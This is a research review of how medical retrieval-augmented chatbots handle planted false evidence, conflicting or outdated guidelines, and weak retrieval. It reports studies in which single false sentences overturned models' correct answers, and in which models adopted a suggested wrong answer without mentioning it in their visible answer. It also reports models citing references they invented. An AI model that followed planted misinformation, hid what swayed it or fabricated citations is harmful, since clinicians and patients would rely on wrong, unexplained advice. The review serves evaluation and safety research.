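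A model that scored well on the original questions could still be misled by the false sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, had the best original score at 83.5%, but the false sentence overturned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4, at a medium setting, scored 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its correct answers. A hospital that chose between the two by original score would pick the model that the false sentence misled more often.

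Sentences attributed to an authority overturned 69.5% of correct answers, and invented exceptions to the usual treatment overturned 64.1%. A trade-press report, HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, apparently describes the same study as the summary on model size. It reports that Klang and colleagues also found that models accepted false claims more readily when the claims appeared in authoritative clinical prose. This matters for RAG because a curated medical corpus consists almost entirely of such prose.

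Zhou and colleagues asked a 14-member panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers to check a sample of the items. In 84.3% of 89 reviews, the panel judged that the original answer was still correct after the false sentence was added. In the rest, the false sentence may have made another option defensible, so some of the recorded errors may not be errors, but this can't explain a loss of half the correct answers. The panel also reviewed answers that the false text had misled, and identified serious potential harm in 38.2% of them.

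### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

A false sentence can support a wrong answer with invented facts, or it can state that the answer is correct. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two on 8,627 MedMisBench questions. For each question, they took the existing fabricated evidence, such as a false claim about which duct drains a segment of the liver, and wrote an assertion for the same wrong option, such as "The correct answer is D." In both cases, the false sentence came after the answer options, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

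They tested the small open model R1-14B, OpenAI's larger open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4. The last three columns of the table give the share of questions on which each model chose the targeted wrong option.

| Model | Accuracy with no added sentence | Wrong option, no added sentence | Wrong option, fabricated evidence | Wrong option, bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 47.4% | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
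| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the fabricated evidence, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that fabricated evidence gives a capable model something to check. When the evidence was true and supported the correct option, every model chose that option more than 88% of the time, so GPT-5.4 did distinguish true evidence from false. It followed fabricated evidence least often on questions from MedQA, where its original accuracy was highest, at 89.6%. It did so on 12.8% of those questions, compared with about 26% on the other two sets.

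A bare assertion contains no facts to check. In an exam format, the model may also mistake "The correct answer is D" for an answer key. Guidelines don't refer to exam options, so the 48.6% figure probably overstates the risk from ordinary documents. But web pages and summaries often make a milder kind of bare assertion when they call something "the treatment of choice" without giving a reason.

The effect of the assertion depended heavily on its apparent source. It raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when attributed to an authority, 53 points when given no source, and only 4 points when attributed to the patient. The other two models also gave patients' claims much less weight. Some discount is reasonable because a patient's opinion about a diagnosis is weaker evidence than a guideline. But the model has no way to verify that a sentence comes from a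 guideline, and it seems to give the label much of the weight that the real document would deserve.

The setup also affects these figures. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that fabricated evidence overturned 19.3% of GPT-5.4's correct answers, while Zhou and colleagues reported 36.1% for the same model at the same reasoning setting. The smaller study used a different prompt and left out two of the five datasets, and the missing datasets may account for part of the gap.

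### What the visible answer reveals

When false evidence misleads a model, a clinician might still catch the error if the answer repeats the false claim. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked how often answers did so on 1,153 of the questions, using false sentences with no stated source. They counted fabricated evidence as mentioned if the answer repeated or paraphrased the claim, even when the model presented it as its own knowledge. They counted an assertion as mentioned only if the answer referred to the suggestion itself.

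| Model | Answers that omitted the evidence | Of these, chose the wrong option | Answers that omitted the assertion | Of these, chose the wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 10% | 9% | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54% | 15% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 2% | 87% | 61% |

When GPT-5.4 was given a bare assertion of a wrong answer, it adopted that answer 87% of the time, and 61% of those responses didn't mention the assertion. About 53% of all its responses were therefore wrong in the targeted way without referring to the suggestion, compared with about 1% when it was given fabricated evidence. When GPT-5.4 adopted false evidence, it nearly always repeated the claim in its answer, so a clinician who notices the claim and doubts it can look it up.

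The two open models also show their reasoning, the working text a model writes before its answer. This text mentioned the false sentence in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than the visible answers did. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's reasoning, so nobody outside the company can check it in the same way. A second model, used to look for signs of outside influence, detected many more misled answers when it read an open model's reasoning than when it read any model's visible answer.

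A false sentence can influence a model's reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such passages of reasoning from R1-14B, cut each one off at various points and attached the first part to the same question without the false sentence. The model then finished the reasoning 30 times from each point. With fabricated evidence, it typically reached a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer about a third of the way through the original reasoning. With the assertion, it reached that level about 70% of the way through. Invented facts therefore seem to affect the reasoning earlier than an assertion does. The researchers caution that they did not compare these results with normal reasoning, in which a model may also settle on its answer late.

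### Do retrieved documents make a model more confident when it is wrong?

Confidence would be a useful warning if it fell whenever the evidence was bad. The standard way to check is expected calibration error, which compares a system's confidence with its accuracy. Researchers sort its answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to group size:

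expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. If false documents then cut the first group's correct answers from 45 to 30 while confidence stayed at 90%, that group's gap would grow to 40 points and the expected calibration error to 26.

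Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested nine models of the time in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, using a variant of this measure that puts similar numbers of answers in each group. They defined confidence as the probability the model gave its preferred option. For 2,206 medical exam questions, they supplied either an explanation of the correct answer or three documents from unrelated questions. The table gives ranges because they also varied where the documents appeared in the prompt.

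| Model | Documents | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | None | 52% | 5.6 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5 | Correct explanation | 86–88% | 7.6–9.8 | 81–84% |
| Phi-3.5 | Three irrelevant | 39–52% | 33.7–43.4 | 80–84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 60% | 4.0 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Correct explanation | 89–93% | 8.8–9.4 | 57–61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Three irrelevant | 39–46% | 18.7–23.6 | 60–62% |

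Irrelevant documents made both models overconfident, and Phi-3.5 severely so. Its average confidence in its wrong answers rose from 51% to at least 80%. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that irrelevant documents rarely increase confidence. This fits several of their models, including the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, but clearly not Phi-3.5.

A large calibration error can also mean too little confidence, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Llama-2-70B's calibration error rose from 2.2 points to between 19.7 and 23.9 when it received the correct explanation. With the explanation placed before the question, it answered 73% of questions correctly, but its average confidence works out to only about 50%. This underconfidence is much less dangerous than Phi-3.5's fault.

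MedCounterFact provides the closest evidence on model confidence when documents are false, which Ozaki and colleagues didn't test. In it, Mo and colleagues measured the probability that four models assigned to their chosen label after reasoning. The median was above 90% even under the sceptical prompt, and it was nearly the same for real treatments and poisons. On this evidence, a clinician can't rely on a model's confidence to tell sound documents from false ones.

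### From planted text to real chatbots

All three 2026 studies measure what happens once false text is in the prompt, but not how often a chatbot retrieves such text, so their error rates aren't the error rates of medical chatbots. To take invented figures, if a chatbot retrieved a misleading passage for one question in 50 and the model followed it 20% of the time, the passages would cause errors in 4 answers out of 1,000. The real frequency depends on the corpus. Misleading text can enter it through an outdated guideline, a fabricated paper or, as Linzmayer and Elhadad point out, a diagnostic error that staff copy from note to note until it looks like established history. Someone may also plant it deliberately.

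The false text was also unusually simple. In MedMisBench it was one sentence with no citation, and in MedCounterFact every report contained the same replacement. A real search may return true passages alongside false ones. Zhou and colleagues tested prompts with a true sentence for the correct option and a false one for every other option. The share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and was below 10% in the stronger commercial configurations. However, these prompts always included a true sentence, and a real search may not return one when documents disagree.

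The multiple-choice format could lead to overestimating or underestimating the harm from false evidence. The correct answer is among the options, which may help the model resist the false evidence. But the format also prevents the model from asking for more information or declining to answer, as a good clinical assistant sometimes should.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released before mid-2026. Later models may well do better, since GPT-5.4 resisted fabricated evidence much more often than the two open models did. But exam scores poorly predicted resistance in MedMisBench, so a hospital would have to test a newer model directly.

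## What happens when sources disagree or are out of date?

In the experiments on false medical evidence, the researchers planted the misleading text, so they knew which source was wrong. When a chatbot searches a real corpus, no one has marked the wrong sources in advance. Two passages may contradict each other because one is wrong, because one is out of date, or because competent experts disagree, and each case calls for a different answer.

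### Wrong, superseded and disputed sources

Some sources were wrong from the start, such as a web page claiming that vaping "is not something harmful at all". A good answer gives the correct advice and doesn't present the page as one side of a debate. If the person asking has probably seen the false claim, the answer should also mention it and explain why it is wrong.

Outdated guidance was accepted advice until its publisher replaced it. In 2024, the European Association of Urology's guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which usually affects the bladder. The association removed its recommendations on the drug in 2025, after US approval for that use was withdrawn, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). A good answer gives the current recommendation and its date. It also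 mentions that the advice has changed, because the patient may have started treatment under the old guideline.

Sources disagree when competent organizations currently give different advice. The American Diabetes Association counts a fasting glucose of 100 to 125 mg/dL as prediabetes, while the World Health Organization's equivalent category starts at 110 mg/dL. A patient with 104 mg/dL is therefore prediabetic by the first standard and normal by the second. The chatbot should give both thresholds, name the organization behind each, and state which one applies where the patient lives. Giving only one would be accurate but would hide a choice from the clinician. Giving the average, 105 mg/dL, would be worse because no organization uses it.

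*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that diagnostic thresholds, approved drug lists and care pathways often vary by country, and that models trained mostly on US medical text may fall back on US conventions. Models are also poor at identifying whose guidance they are giving. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), no model gave the right guideline title more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international organization.

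*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) notes that guidelines for different diseases also conflict, which is a problem for patients with several illnesses. A kidney guideline and a heart guideline may both be current and sound but recommend incompatible treatments for the same person.

*Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI treats patient outcomes, describes an answer from OpenEvidence, a literature assistant for clinicians. The answer was based on 2018 guidelines that rely on a widely available proxy measure, and it did not account for the patient's more precise laboratory results. Newer sources treat those results differently, but the clinician could not tell from the answer that sources disagreed.

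### HealthContradict: pairs of real web pages

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of real web pages, one of which was wrong. The questions and pages came from the TREC Health Misinformation Track, a research exercise that tests search engines on questions people ask about treatments. Experts had answered each question using scientific evidence, and assessors had labeled web pages by the answer they supported. Each pair has a "yes" page and a "no" page on the same question, and each page is used only once. For "Can coffee help you lose weight?", one page calls green coffee useful for weight loss and the other dismisses the idea. The factual answer is yes, based on a meta-analysis of caffeine studies.

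This produced 920 pairs from 81 questions. The pages average 2,347 words, so they resemble web search results much more than the single false sentences in MedMisBench do.

The researchers tested three general-purpose open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a medically trained version of each, and two commercial models. Each model answered yes or no from memory, with the correct page, with the incorrect page, and with both pages in each order. The table leaves out the two smallest models, which did worse than chance when answering from memory.

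| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical version of Llama-3.1-8B) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical version of Qwen2.5-7B) | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
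| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would score 73.5%. The models scored only a little higher than that from memory, and every model fell below 73.5% when given the incorrect page.

The open models in the table all did worse with mixed evidence (both pages) than with no pages. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o improved with the pages in either order and GPT-4.1-mini improved in one order, although the paper says that every model did worse. The two general open models also lost accuracy when they received only the correct page. Text length may be part of the reason, since Llama-3.1-8B and its medical version both did best on the shortest texts.

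Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training helps a model use correct pages and resist incorrect ones. It did improve the use of correct pages in all three pairs of models, but the medical version of Qwen2.5-7B followed the incorrect page more often than the original did.

They also conclude that models fail more often by keeping a wrong answer from memory than by adopting one from an incorrect page. Meditron3-8B kept 38.3% of its wrong answers when given the correct page, and abandoned 31.9% of its right answers when given the incorrect one. But the model answered most questions correctly from memory, so the second percentage applies to many more answers. Across all 920 pairs, it kept a wrong answer despite the correct page in about 7% and abandoned a right answer after seeing the incorrect page in about a quarter.

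The prompts also told the models to answer from the page provided. A model that followed this instruction when the page was wrong scored zero, so the "incorrect page" column partly measures how often models ignored the instruction. The mixed conditions are fairer because the instruction doesn't favor either page.

### The same two pages in a different order

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on the same 920 pairs, and measured confidence as well as accuracy. The table gives averages across the six models. Calibration error is again the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.50 means confidence doesn't help identify errors.

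| Evidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Right answer more confident than wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 | 0.67 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 5.7 | 0.81 |
| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 45.6 | 0.48 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4% | 16.8 | 0.65 |

The bottom two rows contain the same evidence. All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first, by 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.3 points for Phi-4. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Qwen3.5-9B.

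Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers, and 18.6% on average. Because the answers are yes or no, each change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The averages imply that putting the incorrect page first changed about 15% of answers from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two kinds of change nearly cancel out, which explains why its accuracy differed little even though more than one in ten of its answers depended on the order.

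One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The correct page says that the right workouts raise HDL cholesterol, the protective kind, and reduce triglycerides. The other page says that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol but strengthens the heart. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when the other did, giving its answer a probability of almost 100% both times. The pages barely contradict each other, since one describes effects on particular blood fats and the other denies a direct effect on cholesterol. A good answer would have explained this, but the yes-or-no format didn't allow it.

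The models also did not reliably become less confident when pages disagreed. When Han and colleagues placed the correct page before the incorrect one, four of the six models became more confident than they had been with the incorrect page alone. Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered confidence by only about 5 or 6 percentage points on average.

These results matter for RAG because a retriever often puts the most similar passage first, whether or not it is correct. But some models may not favor the first page. In the HealthContradict experiments, Qwen2.5-7B and the small medical version of Llama did slightly better when the correct page came second.

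The two studies also got different results for Meditron3-8B, which scored 60.8% with the incorrect page in the first study and 42.8% in the second. The studies used identical documents and nearly identical instructions, but Han and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:" and used the models' chat formatting where it was available. These small changes may explain the gap, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that a model's use of memory could depend heavily on the wording of the question.

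### Models that endorse both the old advice and the new

A chatbot that accepts a current recommendation may also accept the one it replaced. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, using a benchmark called both ConflictMedQA and DriftMedQA. They took 195 current recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines and wrote an incompatible "outdated" version of each, changing a diagnostic threshold, the patients covered, the treatment, the way of delivering care or the strength of the recommendation.

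A language model then wrote 11 clinical scenarios for each version, one neutral and ten that each added a complication, such as a patient's self-diagnosis or lack of money. With two versions of 195 recommendations, this made 4,290 scenarios. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each one.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but also about 60% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% of the current advice and about 72% of the outdated advice. The overall score averages the share of current advice endorsed and the share of outdated advice rejected, so a model that endorsed everything would score 0.50. GPT-4o had the best overall score, at 0.65.

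The researchers also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs with both versions endorsed / pairs with at least one version endorsed

If a model endorsed only the current version in 40 pairs, only the outdated version in 10 and both in 50, its ratio would be 50/100, or 0.50. Ministral-8B had the lowest ratio, 0.34, and the average across models was above 0.50 for changes of treatment. Ministral contradicted itself less partly because it rejected so much advice. It rejected 80% of the outdated advice, but its overall score was no higher than 0.60, so it can have endorsed at most about 40% of the current advice.

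The main weakness of ConflictMedQA is that the researchers invented its "outdated" advice, so no model could have learned it from an old guideline. The benchmark therefore tests whether models accept subtly wrong advice, and is a weaker test of how they treat superseded advice.

### What retrieval and preference training changed

Wu, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was retrieval. They built a corpus of the 195 current recommendations and gave the model the two closest matches to each scenario, which included the right recommendation 92% of the time. Every model they tested with retrieval endorsed more of the current advice, but the effect on outdated advice was mixed. Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B rejected less of it than they had without retrieval, and Llama's conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70. A passage on the same subject seems to have made these two models more likely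 to agree with whatever the scenario proposed, even when the passage contradicted the proposal.

The other remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses. In each pair, one response endorsed the current version of a recommendation and the other endorsed the outdated version. Training made the first response more probable and the second less so. This lowered the conflict ratio in the three small models that the researchers could train, though Llama's fell only from 0.45 to 0.43.

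Combining the two worked best. Llama's ratio fell to 0.26, and Ministral's fell from 0.34 to 0.10. But the models were trained on the same 195 pairs used in the test scenarios until they had memorized them. The result shows that memorized advice can carry over to a new patient story, but not that training on some guidelines helps with others. The retrieval corpus was also unrealistic because it contained no outdated documents.

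### Real guideline revisions

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of real guidelines from the same organization. Each of its 721 questions offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. GPT-4o chose the outdated one only 7.6% of the time, but it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions.

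That is far below the 60% of outdated advice that GPT-4o endorsed in ConflictMedQA. The questions differ, but the format probably explains much of the gap. A model that sees old and new advice side by side can compare them. If it sees only the old advice, as when a chatbot retrieves only an obsolete guideline, it has to recognize unprompted that something newer exists.

Accuracy also declined steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines are better represented in training data because more people have cited them. If so, a model may answer less accurately about last year's guideline than about the one before it, even if its training data included both.

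Search tools had mixed effects. One toolset raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure, the system found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that seemed to conflict with it, and the final answer was wrong. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to this conflict, though a single case can't establish that.

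### Contradictory research abstracts

Many medical chatbots search research papers directly, and these contradict each other more often than guidelines do. To study this problem, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, took official consumer leaflets for 1,476 medicines and turned the six standard headings into questions, such as how to use the drug and what side effects it has. For each question, they retrieved PubMed abstracts published between 1975 and 2025.

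To find contradictions, the researchers used software that compares similar sentences from two abstracts and estimates the probability that one contradicts the other. Five models then answered each question using the five highest-ranked abstracts in one condition, the five most contradictory in another, and the five least contradictory in a third. They scored each answer mainly by how closely its words and meaning matched the leaflet.

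They report that word overlap fell by an average of 18.2% between the highest-ranked abstracts and the most contradictory ones, but the scores in their results table show a fall of only 12% to 13%. Even that overstates the effect of contradiction, because the most contradictory abstracts may also have been less relevant to the question. A better comparison is between the most and least contradictory sets, where the difference was about 2% to 6%, depending on the model.

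Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy. "Take this medicine with food" and "Do not take this medicine with food" share nearly all their words. The study therefore provides weak evidence that contradictory abstracts make answers less like the official leaflet, and almost no evidence about whether they make answers more dangerous.

### Why the newest source is not always the best

Trusting the most recent document settles a disagreement when an organization has replaced its own guideline, but the date alone doesn't show that it has. A rule that discarded everything more than five years old would remove Mayfield's 1998 article, which gives the diabetes threshold still in use, and keep the 2024 urology guideline, which its publisher revised the following year.

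A newer paper may also be weaker. A small trial published this month doesn't outweigh a six-year-old guideline based on twenty larger trials. Doctors once believed that intensive glucose control helped critically ill patients, and at one time the newest evidence supported it. Wu, Xu and colleagues recount that a later trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that intensive control increased deaths. The later trial deserved more trust because of its quality rather than its date.

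Javadi and colleagues found that contradictions were more common among recent abstracts. About half or more of the abstracts from 2010 onward had a high contradiction score, while most from before 2000 had a low one. Some recent papers will have corrected old errors and others will themselves turn out to be wrong, but the software can't distinguish between the two.

Their own ranking method shows how easily a preference for new papers can enter a system. It included a date score, which they describe as a way to favor documents from different periods. But the score runs from 0 for the oldest abstract to 1 for the newest, so it simply rewards recency:

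ranking score = 0.7 × (0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × redundancy) + 0.3 × date score

Relevance here is the cosine similarity between the question and the abstract, and redundancy is the abstract's similarity to its closest neighbor. If the oldest and newest abstracts are equally redundant, the oldest needs a relevance score 0.61 higher to rank equally. Few abstracts on the same drug are likely to differ that much in relevance, so the newest would nearly always rank higher.

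A document can also be much newer than the evidence in it. *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts* points out that a systematic review weighs conflicting studies, but only those available when it was written. A review published in 2026 may have stopped collecting studies in 2024, and a web page with this week's date may repeat a textbook from 1995.

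An old guideline may still be in force because nobody has found a reason to change it. Or better evidence may have appeared, but the next revision isn't due for several years. A clinician can't tell which is true from the publication date alone. They also need to know whether the same organization has issued a later version, whether that version changed the recommendation in question, and what evidence has come out since.

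## How does retrieval fail, and why do citations not reveal it?

A chatbot can make mistakes even when every document in its corpus is accurate and current, because the retriever may pick passages that don't help with the question, or the model may overlook the ones that do. Measuring these failures requires reading the retrieved passages as well as the answers. Kim and colleagues did this in a Yale-led evaluation released in November 2025, in which 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgments about 800 answers.

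GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each answered 200 questions twice, once with 16 retrieved passages and once without any. Patients had sent 100 of the questions to an online consultation service. The other 100 were long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Every question had a reference answer, divided into about ten facts that a correct answer must contain. For the patient questions, human annotators had chosen these facts from a physician's reply. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from the published explanation, so some may matter more to a student than to a clinician.

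### What the retriever found

Annotators called a passage relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one required fact. A passage on the right subject that supported no required fact counted as irrelevant, a stricter rule than most search engineers use.

| Measure | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
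| Questions with an irrelevant passage ranked first | 63% | 82% | about 73% |
| Required facts that the top 16 supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The models received about 16 passages per question, of which about 3.5 were useful. Annotators agreed well on which passages were relevant, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Results were worse on every measure for the exam-style questions, and the researchers suspect that the dense medical histories in these questions hinder the search. The detail that decides the case may have little influence on the vector that represents the question in the search.

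The corpus also mixed different kinds of sources, including 23.9 million PubMed articles and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama then described the fictional character.

Other retrieval failures are harder to notice. Sahoo and colleagues (2026), working on a shared exercise in finding biomedical evidence, describe an "entailment trap" in which retrievers that compare vectors rank passages too highly when they agree with a claim and miss passages that refute it. For example, one study might report that a biomarker is correlated with a disease, while another finds no association after adjusting for other factors. A standard retriever tends to return the first study and miss the second.

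Patient details can also change the result. *Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* altered the demographic details in exam questions and found that three medical RAG systems were much more sensitive to the changes than two models without retrieval. Even the same question may return different sources. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, several people entered the same prompts into the same tools. OpenEvidence scored 87% for returning the same articles each time, Perplexity 63% and ChatGPT 21%. A clinician who repeats a question to check an answer may therefore be reading different evidence.

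### What the models did with the passages

Kim and colleagues next compared the references each model gave with the passages it had received. Precision is the share of cited passages that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the model cited.

In a typical answer, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones, a precision of 41%. Its recall was 49%, so it left about half of the relevant evidence unused. Llama had a similar precision, 43%, but a recall of only 28%, although elsewhere the paper puts the share of relevant evidence it used at 34%. Neither model was good at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones, although GPT-4o used more of both.

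Some references matched none of the retrieved passages because the models had produced them from what they had learned in training. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not find 13% of GPT-4o's unmatched references online, or 77% of Llama's. Many of the missing references had invented titles or authors. As a share of all references, about 29% of Llama's and just over 1% of GPT-4o's were untraceable.

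### Did retrieval make the answers worse?

Residents and clinical fellows then judged whether each statement in the answers was true. With retrieval, the share of answers with no false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. Answers averaged about 20 statements, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer, so a small change in the share of true statements can produce a larger change in the share of answers with no false statements.

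These losses are modest. Six points is 12 answers out of 200, and both models ran with some randomness, so a second run might give a different gap. The clinicians agreed only moderately about which statements were true, but each judged all four answers to a question, so a strict or lenient judge would have affected every version alike. Retrieval may not have done much harm here, but it clearly didn't bring the improvement users expect.

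The results for completeness show why. Agreement was better on this task, at 0.74. Retrieval lowered the share of required facts in the answers by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama, but its effect on a given fact depended on whether the retriever had found it and whether the model had cited it.

| Required fact | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, with retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, with retrieval |
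|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Retrieval helped when the retriever found the fact and the model used it. When the retriever missed the fact, Llama left out things that it had included when it had no documents. It seems to have limited its answers to what the passages contained. The retriever missed two-thirds of the required facts, so the losses outweighed the gains.

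Some of the false statements were retrieval-induced errors, in which a model answers correctly without retrieval and wrongly with it. These errors can occur even when the retrieved passages are accurate. Without retrieval, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal. With retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that didn't apply to the case. When a patient asked what amount of Advil was safest to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg, probably because several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as their standard single dose. When someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but gave the length of the flu season after retrieving passages about past epidemics.

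OpenAI and Meta have since replaced both models, and newer ones may choose better among the passages they receive. The retriever's figures don't depend on the model in this way, because the search software picked the 16 passages before either model saw them. A newer chatbot that writes its own search queries could improve on those figures, and Kim and colleagues had some success with filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question.

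### A benchmark in which retrieval helped

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, report a very different result. They wrote 50 questions about the German national guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. Five models answered each question with and without five passages from that guideline. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not among the five, graded the answers without being told which had used retrieval. It scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 against a reference answer from the guideline, and flagged a hallucination if the answer invented specifics or contradicted the reference or established knowledge.

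| Model | Answers flagged, no retrieval | Answers flagged, with retrieval | Gain in accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |
| All five | 42% | 4% | 0.64 |

The gains in accuracy for GPT-5 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant, partly because those models already scored above 4 and had little room to improve. The hallucination rate fell sharply for every model. It also fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a guideline for a jaw disease.

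### Why the two studies disagree

Error rates without retrieval were fairly similar in the two studies. In the Yale-led evaluation, 32% of GPT-4o's answers contained a false statement, and the judge in the guideline benchmark flagged 28% of GPT-5's. With retrieval, the figures were 38% and 4%, respectively. The measures are not identical, but the gap with retrieval is too large for differences in definition to explain.

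The corpus probably matters most. Vollmer and colleagues searched one 156-page document that they knew contained the answers. Their software combined vector search with keyword search, re-ranked the results, and found 92% of the relevant sections in the top five passages. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of passages and found a third of the required facts. Kim and colleagues' completeness figures fit this explanation, since answers were more complete when the retriever found the fact and the model used it.

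Using a single guideline also avoids most of the problems that come from conflicting sources, because the system can't retrieve a superseded edition or another organization's thresholds. The benchmark's reference answers came from the same guideline as the passages, so any answer faithful to the guideline counted as factual. A hospital tool that searches one approved protocol is in a similar position if the protocol is current and staff ask only about what it covers. A chatbot that searches the literature or the web is much more like the system in the Yale-led evaluation.

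The questions also differed. Of the 50 in the benchmark, 39 asked for a specific fact from the guideline or the strength of one of its recommendations, and only five were case vignettes. The prompt told models to give recommendation grades where possible. A model without the guideline could easily invent a grade, which would count as a hallucination. This may have raised the 42% figure well above the rate for ordinary clinical questions.

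The human reviewers' results were less consistent than the automated judge's. In an earlier round, three surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval. They flagged 7.3% for a GPT-5 system that had the guideline, a higher rate than for three of the four models that answered without any documents. Their definition of a hallucination was close to the judge's. In a later round, which included the answers in the table, the surgeons flagged 16.5% of all answers and the judge flagged 18.2%. Vollmer and colleagues regard the two rounds as not directly comparable and prefer the judge's figures. But if the same reviewers' standards can change this much between rounds, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

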